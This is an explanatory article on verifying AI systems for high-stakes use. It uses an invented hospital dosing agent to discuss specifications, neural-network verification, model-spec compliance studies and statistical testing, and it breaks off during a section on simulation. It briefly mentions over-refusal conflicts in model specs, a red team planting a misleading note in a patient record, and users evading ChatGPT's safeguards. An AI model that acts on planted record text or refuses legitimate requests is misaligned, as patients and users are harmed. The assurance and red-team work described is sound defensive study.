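# Verifying AI systems for high-stakes use: specifications, simulations, red teams and postmortems

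## What AI assurance is and what its evidence must show

AI assurance is the work of producing evidence and arguments that justify confidence in an AI system for a stated use. Developers do part of this work, and outside auditors, testing firms and government bodies do the rest. Those who rely on assurance usually cannot inspect the system themselves. They include hospitals that buy the system, regulators that decide whether to allow it, insurers that price its risk, and patients.

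The UK government describes AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of the people who do this work, uses that description and includes audits, impact assessments, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and mathematical proofs about software among assurance practices. The 15 practitioners and experts interviewed for the study broadly agreed that the purpose of assurance is to check claims about performance and risk, but they disagreed on how assessors should apply the required skills.

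Safety engineers use the word "assurance" more strictly. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will never show certain harmful behaviours, or will do so very rarely, say no more than once in a million demands. A demand is one occasion on which the system has to act. On this view, a developer who halves a model's error rate has not assured the model until someone can justify a limit that the errors will not exceed.

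Bloomfield and Rushby add that normally only systems whose harms must be rare need assurance. High-stakes deployment can be defined in the same way, as a use in which one failure can kill or injure someone, or do other damage that is hard to undo, so failures must stay below a limit set in advance.

### An invented hospital

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, to place 500,000 medication orders a year. For each order, the agent reads the patient's record, works out the dose and enters the order in the hospital's ordering software. The hospital tolerates at most one serious dosing error per 100,000 orders, a rate of 10⁻⁵, or up to five serious errors a year.

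Bloomfield and Rushby offer a rough scale, which they call speculative, that helps show how demanding the hospital's limit is. Weak assurance supports a failure rate of about 10⁻³, modest assurance about 10⁻⁶, and strong assurance about 10⁻⁹. At the hospital's volume, 10⁻³ would mean 500 serious errors a year, 10⁻⁶ one every two years, and 10⁻⁹ one in two thousand years. The hospital's limit lies between weak and modest. It is far less strict than what aircraft makers have to show, but a short trial on one ward would still fall well short of establishing that the system meets it.

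### The claim, the version and the conditions

Evidence has to support a claim. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) ask AI developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely to be true. Many of the claims developers make are too vague for this. For example, it is hard for outsiders to check a promise never to build systems for harmful purposes, or a claim that "the agent is safe".

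A claim that the hospital could check would be that version 3.2 of the agent, used on the adult wards with the present drug list and ordering software, makes at most one serious dosing error per 100,000 orders. This specifies a behaviour and a limit, a version, and the conditions of use. If the supplier swaps the underlying language model, the old evidence describes a different system. If the hospital extends the agent to the children's ward, where doses depend heavily on body weight, the evidence no longer covers the use, even though the version is the same. Many assessments lack a claim this specific. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay from Fathom, a group that argues for independent assurance, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN complains that the field lacks a clear description of what an assessor is evaluating.

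Operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and settings for which someone makes a safety claim. The international standards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws on include such conditions in their definitions of reliability and safety. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), reliability means performing as required "under given conditions", and a safe system is one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". A claim that a system is reliable is therefore incomplete unless it names the conditions. Naming them is hard, and Bloomfield and Rushby regard the assumptions about a system's environment as often the most difficult and error-prone part of the engineering effort.

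Verification means checking whether a system meets its stated requirements. NIST's glossary, using wording from the quality standard ISO 9000, defines it as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Validation means checking whether those requirements are the right ones for the real use, and NIST's entry for it refers to "the requirements for a specific intended use or application".

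Suppose the hospital requires that no order exceed the maximum dose in its drug table. If testers find no order that does, they have verified the requirement for the orders they tested. But if the table has no separate entry for patients with failing kidneys, who clear many drugs slowly, the agent can meet the requirement and still poison someone. Only validation would catch this, and it takes knowledge of the wards that the supplier may not have. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on AI testing, likewise says that a software provider can verify a product against the specifications it received, while validation requires insight into the user and the context. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work that found hazards of this sort. Jatho and colleagues applied a hazard analysis method to a machine-learning system for monitoring prescription drugs and found previously unrecognised risks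 arising from how people and the system interact.

The vocabulary is still unsettled. NIST published a draft evaluation framework in August 2026, announced in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and the first item it invited comment on was how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

### Where the approach came from

Bloomfield and Rushby trace assurance back to the Code of Hammurabi, which nearly 4,000 years ago prescribed death for a builder whose badly constructed house collapsed and killed its owner. Steam engines and railways brought new hazards and procedures to control them, such as signalling rules to keep two trains off the same track. Modern assurance comes from dependability engineering, the discipline of building computer-based systems that rarely fail and justifying confidence that they rarely will.

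Civil aviation shows why justification became a separate discipline. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of an aircraft type. A modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, from which Bloomfield and Rushby derive a maximum failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about a billion hours of operation, which is some 115,000 years for one system or more than a century for a thousand copies running in parallel.

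Engineers analyse an aircraft's hazards, examine the design until they understand why it should work, and check the construction against the design. The confidence they gain makes a feasible amount of testing stronger evidence than it would be alone. Once the aircraft is in service, airlines report incidents, investigators examine them, and the regulator orders repairs or grounds the fleet, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Engineers in the aviation, nuclear and defence industries commonly set out their reasoning in a safety case, which consists of claims, the evidence for them and the arguments that connect the two.

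Researchers later carried parts of this into AI. In 2018 a group at the AI company DeepMind divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same three headings in its *Key Concepts in AI Safety* series. Specification concerns whether a system's behaviour matches its designer's intentions, robustness whether it stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and assurance whether human operators can analyse and understand it. This sense of assurance is much narrower than the engineers' sense, and the difference is a common cause of confusion between the two literatures.

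In a 2020 report, Brundage and 58 co-authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes argued that ethics principles were not enough, because they are not binding and outsiders cannot tell whether a company follows them. They observed that airline passengers trust the technologies, laws and institutions around a manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety. Their ten recommendations included that developers run red team exercises and share information about incidents, and that a task force work out how to conduct and fund third-party audits. They suggested that AI auditors could build on the framework of claims, arguments and evidence used in the nuclear and aviation industries.

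Confidence in an aircraft rests on near-complete understanding of how its critical systems work. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, where training produces the behaviour and the inner workings remain opaque. They propose trusting the AI component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers can assure by traditional methods. In the hospital, this could be a conventional program that blocks any order above a fixed dose. Other researchers try to assure the model itself through careful training, built-in restrictions and automated examination. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many systems need both approaches, since the surrounding systems may themselves depend on AI to perceive their environment. Enforcing a dose limit is much easier than checking whether a permitted dose suits the particular patient, and for that check the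 hospital has to rely largely on evidence about how the agent behaves.

### The four sources of evidence

A specification states what the system must and must not do, precisely enough to test against. It is the standard for judging the other evidence. For some software, engineers can prove mathematically that the program meets its specification.

A simulation runs the system in a copy of its working environment. The hospital's agent might place orders for fictitious patients in a duplicate of the ordering software, where a wrong dose harms nobody.

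A red team is a group of people or programs that deliberately try to make the system fail. For example, a red team might plant a misleading note in a patient's record to see whether the agent will act on it.

A postmortem is a structured investigation of a failure in real use. It sets out what happened, why, and what must change.

### Five tests of the evidence

How much an outsider should rely on evidence of any of these kinds depends on its relevance to the claim, its strength, the independence of whoever produced it, whether others can reproduce it, and how soon it becomes outdated.

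The evidence must first be relevant, because a rigorous answer to the wrong question does not help the hospital. NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether a system is secure but tests only the model. The findings leave out the infrastructure around the model, so they do not describe the security of the whole system. Similarly, when the question is about dosing, a high score in a medical examination shows that the model knows some pharmacology, but not whether the agent reads the right line of the record and enters the right unit in the order form.

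The strength of evidence is how far it should move a reasonable person's confidence. Small samples mislead badly when the failures that matter are rare. If the agent's true rate of serious errors were one in 10,000, ten times what the hospital tolerates, it would still get through 1,000 randomly chosen test orders without a serious error about nine times in ten. Counts from real use can mislead too. If the true rate is exactly at the hospital's limit and errors are independent, about one year in four will bring seven or more errors instead of the expected five. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, a NIST draft on benchmark tests of language models recommends that evaluators report their uncertainty using confidence intervals or standard errors. It also warns that a model with internet access during a test may look up the answers, in which case the score is weak evidence however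 many questions the test contains.

Independence matters because the party that knows most about a system usually also wants to sell it. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) says developers must follow good practice and let others see that they do. An outside auditor can help by examining confidential material and vouching for the developer's claims. Groves and colleagues distinguish three degrees of independence. In first-party assurance a company assesses its own product, in second-party assurance it hires the assessor, and in third-party assurance the assessor has no contract with it. They admit that the line between second and third party is blurred in practice. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, calls purely independent evaluation "nearly impossible" at present in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* She and the essay's publisher would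 both benefit from a larger market for such services, but an evaluator gains little by admitting how dependent evaluators are. An independent assessor with little access may also miss problems that the developer's own engineers would find quickly, so the hospital should ask both who did the assessment and what they could see.

Evidence is reproducible if another competent team can repeat the procedure and get about the same result. NIST's definition of testing includes a specified, repeatable procedure. The same input to an AI system can produce different outputs on different runs, so a second team should usually expect to reproduce an error rate rather than an individual answer. Reproducing results is even harder with agents, because one early step can change all the later ones. Shea Brown of the assurance firm BABL AI says in the Fathom essay that a repeatable test of an agent is very difficult,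 and that if the client has not built the means to run one, an auditor can at best run a red team or test small components one at a time. NIST began its announcement of the benchmark draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, by acknowledging that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluation are "only beginning to emerge".

Finally, evidence about an AI system goes out of date, because the system may change with every supplier update and the world around it changes too. A financial auditor, by contrast, examines a fixed set of books, and a toaster behaves much the same the day after its safety test. NIST treats evaluation results in general as time-bound but considers the problem especially pronounced for AI, because some systems keep learning in use and changes in the environment can alter the statistical patterns a model relies on.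 The hospital's test report should therefore give its date and list the changes that would make it invalid, such as a new model version, new instructions to the agent, a drug added to the list since the test, or a ward the test didn't include.

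## Specifications: stating what the system must do

Suppose the hospital's agent orders one gram of paracetamol every four hours for an adult. One gram is a normal single dose, but this adds up to six grams a day, well over the usual adult limit of four. A tester whose only rule is a maximum single dose has to pass the order, while one who also has a daily limit has to fail it. The results differ only because the rules do, and without any rule neither tester would have a result to report.

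Dependability engineers such as Bloomfield and Rushby say a system fails when it departs from behaviour that people have specified explicitly or expect implicitly. Implicit expectations are a poor basis for a test, because two competent pharmacists may hold different ones and so report different error rates for the same agent. A program that has to stop the agent's mistakes on the ward can't rely on them either, because it can detect only mistakes that someone has defined. Explicit requirements can also be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many failures of complex systems to parts that each met their requirements but interacted in unforeseen ways, and engineers sometimes learn of such gaps only from an accident.

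Specifications for AI systems come in four main forms. One is a mathematical property, a statement about inputs and outputs that is either true or false, such as "no order for any adult patient exceeds the maximum in the drug table." Engineers can sometimes prove such a statement.

A numerical performance threshold allows some failures but limits their number, as in the hospital's limit of one serious error per 100,000 orders. That limit needs a definition of a serious error, a rule for choosing the cases and a unit to count by. The choice of unit can make the system seem more or less safe. If the average patient receives 20 orders, one error per 100,000 orders is one per 5,000 patients.

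A description of operating conditions states where the other requirements apply. Deployment can change these conditions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that completes a million test miles safely. Human drivers then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. Similarly, doctors might check the agent's orders less carefully after a few good months, and the original trial would no longer reflect how the hospital works.

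Finally, a behaviour document describes in ordinary language how a general-purpose model should act across many situations. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Developers also use these documents in training, so an unclear sentence can affect both the model's behaviour and any later attempt to judge it.

### Proving a property of a neural network

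Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tried.

An invented dose calculator shows the steps. It is a tiny neural network that takes a patient's weight *w* in kilograms and computes a dose in milligrams:

dose = 2 × max(0, *w* − 10) − max(0, *w* − 60)

Each "max" term is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common component of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The property is that the dose never exceeds 150 mg, and the set of inputs is every weight from 40 to 100 kg, including fractions. The solver, a program that searches for violations, looks for a weight in that range that produces a dose above 150 mg.

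In this range *w* − 10 is always positive, so the solver can treat the first unit as always on. It checks the other unit's two states separately. Up to 60 kg that unit is off and the dose is 2*w* − 20, which is at most 100 mg. Above 60 kg it is on and the dose is *w* + 40, which is at most 140 mg. Neither case can violate the limit, so the proof is complete. If the limit were 120 mg, the solver would return a counterexample, such as a 90 kg patient who gets 130 mg.

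The difficulty is that each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. Their solver lets the ReLU equations be temporarily false while it searches, repairs them one by one, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when repeated repairs have failed. Often it had to split only about a tenth of the units, because the limits on the remaining values then determined whether each of the others was on or off.

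They tried it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. From the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, the system advises "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then replaced the table with 45 small networks of 300 ReLUs each, which together fit into three megabytes. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give wrong advice at points between the simulated ones.

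Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a defined set of situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Proving another property, about distant and slower aircraft, took more than four days of computing for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four.

They also found counterexamples. In one, a network should have advised either "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn but gave neither, and its advice differed from the original table. The team planned to retrain it. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder is far away and slow. The solver found violations in 35 networks. The engineers concluded that the property was too strict and the networks were behaving acceptably, because they have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. A counterexample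 shows that the system doesn't match the specification, but people still have to decide which of the two to correct.

Two limits of this work still matter. The solver used rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues did not claim that its proofs were beyond doubt. The proofs also cover only the advice. They don't show that two aircraft following it will miss each other, which Katz and colleagues left for later.

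### What current tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification tools. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with an average time limit of about two minutes per problem. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool solved 80% of 200 problems. It solved 63% of a set of 60 problems that included some chosen for their difficulty.

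*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the properties set for the competition's largest network, which has 138 million parameters. They specify whether the network's answer may change when anything from one pixel to all 150,528 pixels of a picture are altered. This is much narrower than specifying that the network must recognise objects correctly. In another benchmark, for indoor robots, the properties cover camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre.

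Language models are mostly transformers, a type of network that is harder to verify. The designers of one of the contest's benchmarks shrank its two image-classifying transformers to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each so that the tools might be able to verify them. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier tried on five language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the largest about 500 times the size of the biggest network in the contest. According to the paper, researchers generally consider sound verification infeasible at this scale. The verifier checks every possible output whose probability exceeds a chosen tolerance. But any particular long answer is improbable, so the answers below the tolerance can together make up a large share of what a model writes.

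Other guarantees for language models cover something besides the model's own worst case. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) lists filters placed around the model, statistical statements about a population of prompts, test suites, and monitors that check each action as it happens. One benchmark in the 2026 contest comes close to the hospital's concerns. The task is to prove that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, trained on a dataset about harmful advice from medical chatbots, gives the same verdict across a region containing many rewordings of a sentence. The benchmark's designers suggest using such classifiers as filters for larger systems. But the proof doesn't cover the separate language model that first turns the sentences into numbers, or any rewording that falls outside the region.

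The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up had none, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The organisers want every tool eventually to supply a proof with each claim that a property holds. If a separate, simpler program could check that proof, the hospital would not have to trust the tool that produced it.

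### Guaranteed safe AI

The gap that Katz and colleagues left between advice and collisions is the starting point of a more ambitious proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a description of the surrounding world, engineers can prove things only about a system's outputs, when what people care about is the outcomes. They call their family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI", and it has three components:

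- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of a violation, that others can audit.

In the hospital, the safety specification might be that no order causes a patient serious harm. The world model would have to predict what each dose does to each kind of patient, and what happens when a nurse gives it late.

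Dalrymple and colleagues think testing cannot give enough confidence in powerful systems. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. They compare AI to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models from level 0, which means no world model, to level 5, where the proof holds in every possible world. A simulator that is an opaque trained network is at level 1, and models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited are at level 3. Safety specifications are graded from 0 to 7. A hand-written rule for a limited property, such as the hospital's maximum dose, is at level 3, and a level 7 specification would capture everything humans might want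 in all contexts.

The higher levels are hard to reach because words like "harm" are hard to define. To verify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, engineers would need a very detailed world model, since the effect of advice depends on the circumstances of the person who follows it. They could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to identify beliefs in an opaque network. People also sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed.

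Critics can therefore object that the proof is only as good as a world model and a specification that nobody has proved. Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals speculative. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works on learned world models and concludes that accurate prediction alone does not make such a model safe, since errors in its observations, memory or evaluation of outcomes can lead to dangerous decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to a version of the objection, that the world may be too complex to model well enough.

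Dalrymple and colleagues first reply that the guarantee can include the uncertainty. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe within the model stays safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a year at the hospital, *n* is 500,000 orders. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of a year without any violation is about 61%. If ε is one in 100,000, it is below 1%. The hospital can tolerate a few errors a year, but the guarantee still depends heavily on ε, which has to be estimated from evidence about real patients and wards. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone is not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans.

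Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can become dangerous by carrying out complicated plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This suggests that an accurate model could exist, perhaps inside the AI system, but not that human experts could audit it. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both easy to interpret and highly accurate, so they propose letting the model allow a range of behaviour for each person and requiring safety across the whole range. The hospital would have to show that an order is safe whether the nurse gives it on time, late or twice. If the range is wide enough to be realistic, few orders may pass this test.

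The third reply is the most persuasive. Every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Someone who trusts a ward trial also assumes, usually without saying so, that next year's patients will resemble this year's. Explicit assumptions can still be false, but other people can check them.

Researchers are still working on models that would make ε measurable. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simplified symbolic version that engineers can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error from such a simplification. The proposal is a research agenda, and a product that a hospital could buy is still far off.

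### Testing behaviour documents

Dalrymple and colleagues assign level 2 on their scale to specifications written in natural language and interpreted by an opaque AI system. Behaviour documents fit that description when an AI model interprets them, as in the main studies of compliance.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow their own developers' documents, using the developers' own models as judges. They divided three documents into statements: 46 from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from a set of rules that Google researchers published in 2022. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, generated test prompts, and the team kept 20 for each statement, 2,360 in all. They collected answers from 16 models by six developers, and a judge model assessed whether each answer complied with the statement.

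When each developer's model judged its own answers, compliance was 81.6% for Anthropic, 75.9% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Averaging the verdicts of judges from all three companies gave similar scores. The scores don't measure compliance in everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts to draw out both compliant and non-compliant answers. The models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also no longer current. Still, the scores show that publishing a specification is weak evidence that a model follows it.

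One statement in OpenAI's document requires the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to avoid advice that could cause immediate injury if wrong, and to offer a disclaimer and generic guidance instead. Several models responded to an emergency by explaining how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues think the models served the statement's purpose and the judges applied its wording too narrowly. A developer who trained a model on those verdicts would have been teaching it to withhold CPR instructions.

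In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts between the principles in a model specification. From a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, they drew 150,000 random pairs and had AI models write requests for which no good answer could fully serve both values. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will cut costs by 50%. They added versions of each request that leaned towards one value or the other, and after filtering had more than 410,000 scenarios.

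Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. A classifier scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and the team measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores across models. They reasoned that models trained on the same clear document should behave alike, so wide disagreement may point to a gap or a contradiction in the text.

To test this, they had three AI judges check five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's Model Spec. The majority of judges flagged all five answers as non-compliant or ambiguous in 0.7% of scenarios where the models largely agreed, and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. When five different answers all break the rules, it may be that no answer can satisfy them. Zhang and colleagues found examples of this, such as requests for risky information with a plausible research use. Refusing these requests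 conflicts with the principle "assume best intentions", while answering them conflicts with the safety rules.

They also found the opposite fault, where very different answers all passed. When asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused, but some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered no alternative. The judges accepted all the answers because the document gave no basis for preferring the helpful refusals.

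The judges often disagreed. One flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers and another 35.5%. Their overall agreement was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, two judges differed over whether an educational example about bank loans needed a disclaimer that it was not professional advice. The 9.7% figure is therefore rough, and it comes from scenarios built to cause conflict. Three of the five researchers were working at Anthropic or in its fellows programme while testing a competitor's document, though they say they chose it because no other detailed model specification was public. Still, anyone can check the examples of contradiction against the text.

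*Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when principles conflict or leave gaps, the people who rate a model's answers and the algorithms that train it determine what the model does. A hospital that buys the model inherits the result, probably without knowing that anyone made a choice.

### Three requirements for safe dosing

The hospital can do better than a general document because its task is narrower. Suppose its pharmacists and the supplier turn "safe dosing" into three requirements for version 3.2 of the agent on the adult wards:

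1. **Dose limit.** No single or daily dose exceeds the drug table's maximum for the patient's age, weight and kidney function.
2. **Error rate.** At most one in 100,000 orders placed by the agent contains a serious dosing error, meaning a dose more than double or less than half of what two pharmacists agree is right.
3. **Missing data.** If the record has no weight, or no kidney test from the past 48 hours, the agent places no order and alerts the doctor on duty.

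The dose limit is a mathematical property. Nobody can currently prove that the language model inside the agent will obey it, but engineers could prove that a small conventional program enforces it by checking every order against the table before it reaches the pharmacy. The error rate is a threshold, and supporting it would take hundreds of thousands of error-free test orders. To check the missing-data rule, testers can delete entries from fictitious records and see whether the agent stops.

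Now a patient arrives with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs antibiotics quickly. The patient has no recent kidney test, so the agent places no order and alerts the doctor. The doctor is busy with another emergency and reads the message four hours later, when the patient is dying.

The agent met all three requirements. No dose exceeded the limit. The error rate counts mistakes per order placed, and the agent placed no order. It also followed the missing-data rule, which caused the delay. The pharmacists were thinking about overdoses when they wrote the requirements and had not considered that withholding a drug can also kill.

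They could also require the agent to order antibiotics within an hour when a patient shows signs of sepsis. For this patient, this requirement would contradict the missing-data rule, much as the principles in OpenAI's document contradicted each other. One solution is an exception that allows a standard first dose before the kidney result arrives, for a short list of emergencies and drugs. Doctors would have to decide what goes on that list, because the exception means accepting some risk of overdose to avoid a dangerous delay. The testers would then need new cases, including patients who only appear to have sepsis.

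## Simulation and the number of tests a claim needs

The number of cases the testers need follows from the hospital's error limit. Suppose each test order is an independent random draw from the orders the agent will meet on the wards, and the agent has the same small probability *p* of a serious error on every order. The chance that it completes *n* orders without a serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence rule out every *p* for which that chance is below 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so if *n* tests produce no serious error, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

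The hospital tolerates one serious error in 100,000 orders, so it needs about 300,000 test orders without one. If one serious error occurs, it needs about 474,000 orders, and if two occur, about 630,000. The hospital should set its test plan in advance. If the testers plan 300,000 orders, see one error and then extend the test to 474,000, an agent with exactly the tolerated error rate has a 7.6% chance of passing overall, instead of 5%.

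An agent's error rate also has to be well below the permitted rate for the agent to have a good chance of passing. An agent with half the permitted rate would get through 300,000 orders without a serious error only about 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would do so about 74% of the time. An agent that fails the test may therefore still be safe enough, but the hospital cannot yet claim that it is.

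On the wards, a trial of 300,000 orders would take about seven months. If two pharmacists each spent two minutes checking every order, they would need 20,000 hours in total. An agent exactly at the limit would make an average of three serious errors on real patients during the trial. In a simulation, a hundred copies of the agent that each take a minute per order could finish in 50 hours without harming anyone. The testers would still have to grade the simulated orders and show that they resemble real ones.

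### Cars, aircraft and the limits of counting

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns driverless cars and comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. The benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock estimated that some claims about deaths and injuries would require hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test-driving alone could not provide sufficient evidence of safety.

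Counting failure-free hours is even less practical for aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers whether engineers could instead test a program, repair each fault they find, and predict the repaired version's reliability from the trend. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, and the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

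Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. The hospital's agent partly fits this description, because it places about one order a minute and the hospital can run many copies at once. But they warned that someone must decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered an observer with no earlier opinion of a program who watches it run for a time *t*₀ without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), so there is an even chance that it will last as long again. After 300,000 test orders without a serious error, the formula gives the hospital a 37.5% chance of a year of 500,000 orders without one. That could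 be acceptable to a hospital that tolerates up to five serious errors a year, but not to an aircraft maker.

Good reasons to trust a system's design can reduce the testing it needs. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers who are 95% confident that a system contains no faults can conclude after *n* hours without failure that another 10*n* hours without failure are likely. The hospital could reach that confidence in the small program that enforces its maximum dose, but not in the language model that chooses the dose.

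Some industries have limited the reliability that engineers may claim. Littlewood and Strigini cited guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. The hospital's limit is ten times stricter. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

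### Dependent tests and new versions

A test set often has fewer independent cases than total cases. Suppose testers invent 3,000 patients and use a program to make 100 variants of each, with slightly different ages, weights and wording. If the agent misreads how one patient's record lists kidney function, it will probably misread many of that patient's variants too.

Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so the 300,000 tests are equivalent to about 27,500 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 1 to about 11 serious errors per 100,000 orders. The correction is only approximate when failures are this rare, but the testers should still add different patients before they add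 more variants.

The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Strigini made this point about the RAND argument in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He agreed with RAND's conclusion but noted that the argument assumes the vehicle, its environment and the pattern of driving stay the same.

If the supplier updates the agent every three months, the hospital places only about 125,000 orders between updates and never collects 300,000 on a single version. It could try to rely on the supplier's record instead. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for someone who starts with no opinion, in which the probability that the next attempt succeeds after *n* successes in *n* attempts is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the last four versions all met the limit, the probability that the fifth does is 5/6. Even this figure assumes that the new version resembles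 the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

A repair causes the same problem. Suppose a serious error appears at order 200,000 and the supplier corrects it. The testers cannot remove the error from the record and continue to 300,000, because the earlier orders tested a different system and the correction may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the repaired software for a long time without a failure. So the hospital can either keep testing the faulty version or accept the repair and start counting again.

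Bloomfield and Rushby describe a gradual approach in which testing first justifies a short period of limited use, and if no failures occur, that experience justifies a longer one. They accept that the first users bear more risk, and that the approach is sound only when engineers already have good reason to trust the design. They also say that software updates need separate attention, which gives the hospital a strong reason to build a simulation that can cheaply repeat the full test for every version.

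### Building a simulated ward

A simulation of an agent's work needs people for the agent to deal with, tools for it to use, a supply of cases, and some way to judge the results.

A second language model can play the users. For example, testers can tell it to play a junior doctor who wants pain relief for a patient and will mention the patient's allergy only if asked. This lets the testers run thousands of conversations, but a simulated doctor may be more patient and consistent than a real one on a night shift. To account for this, the testers can compare simulated messages with real ones and write some characters who are hurried, unclear or wrong.

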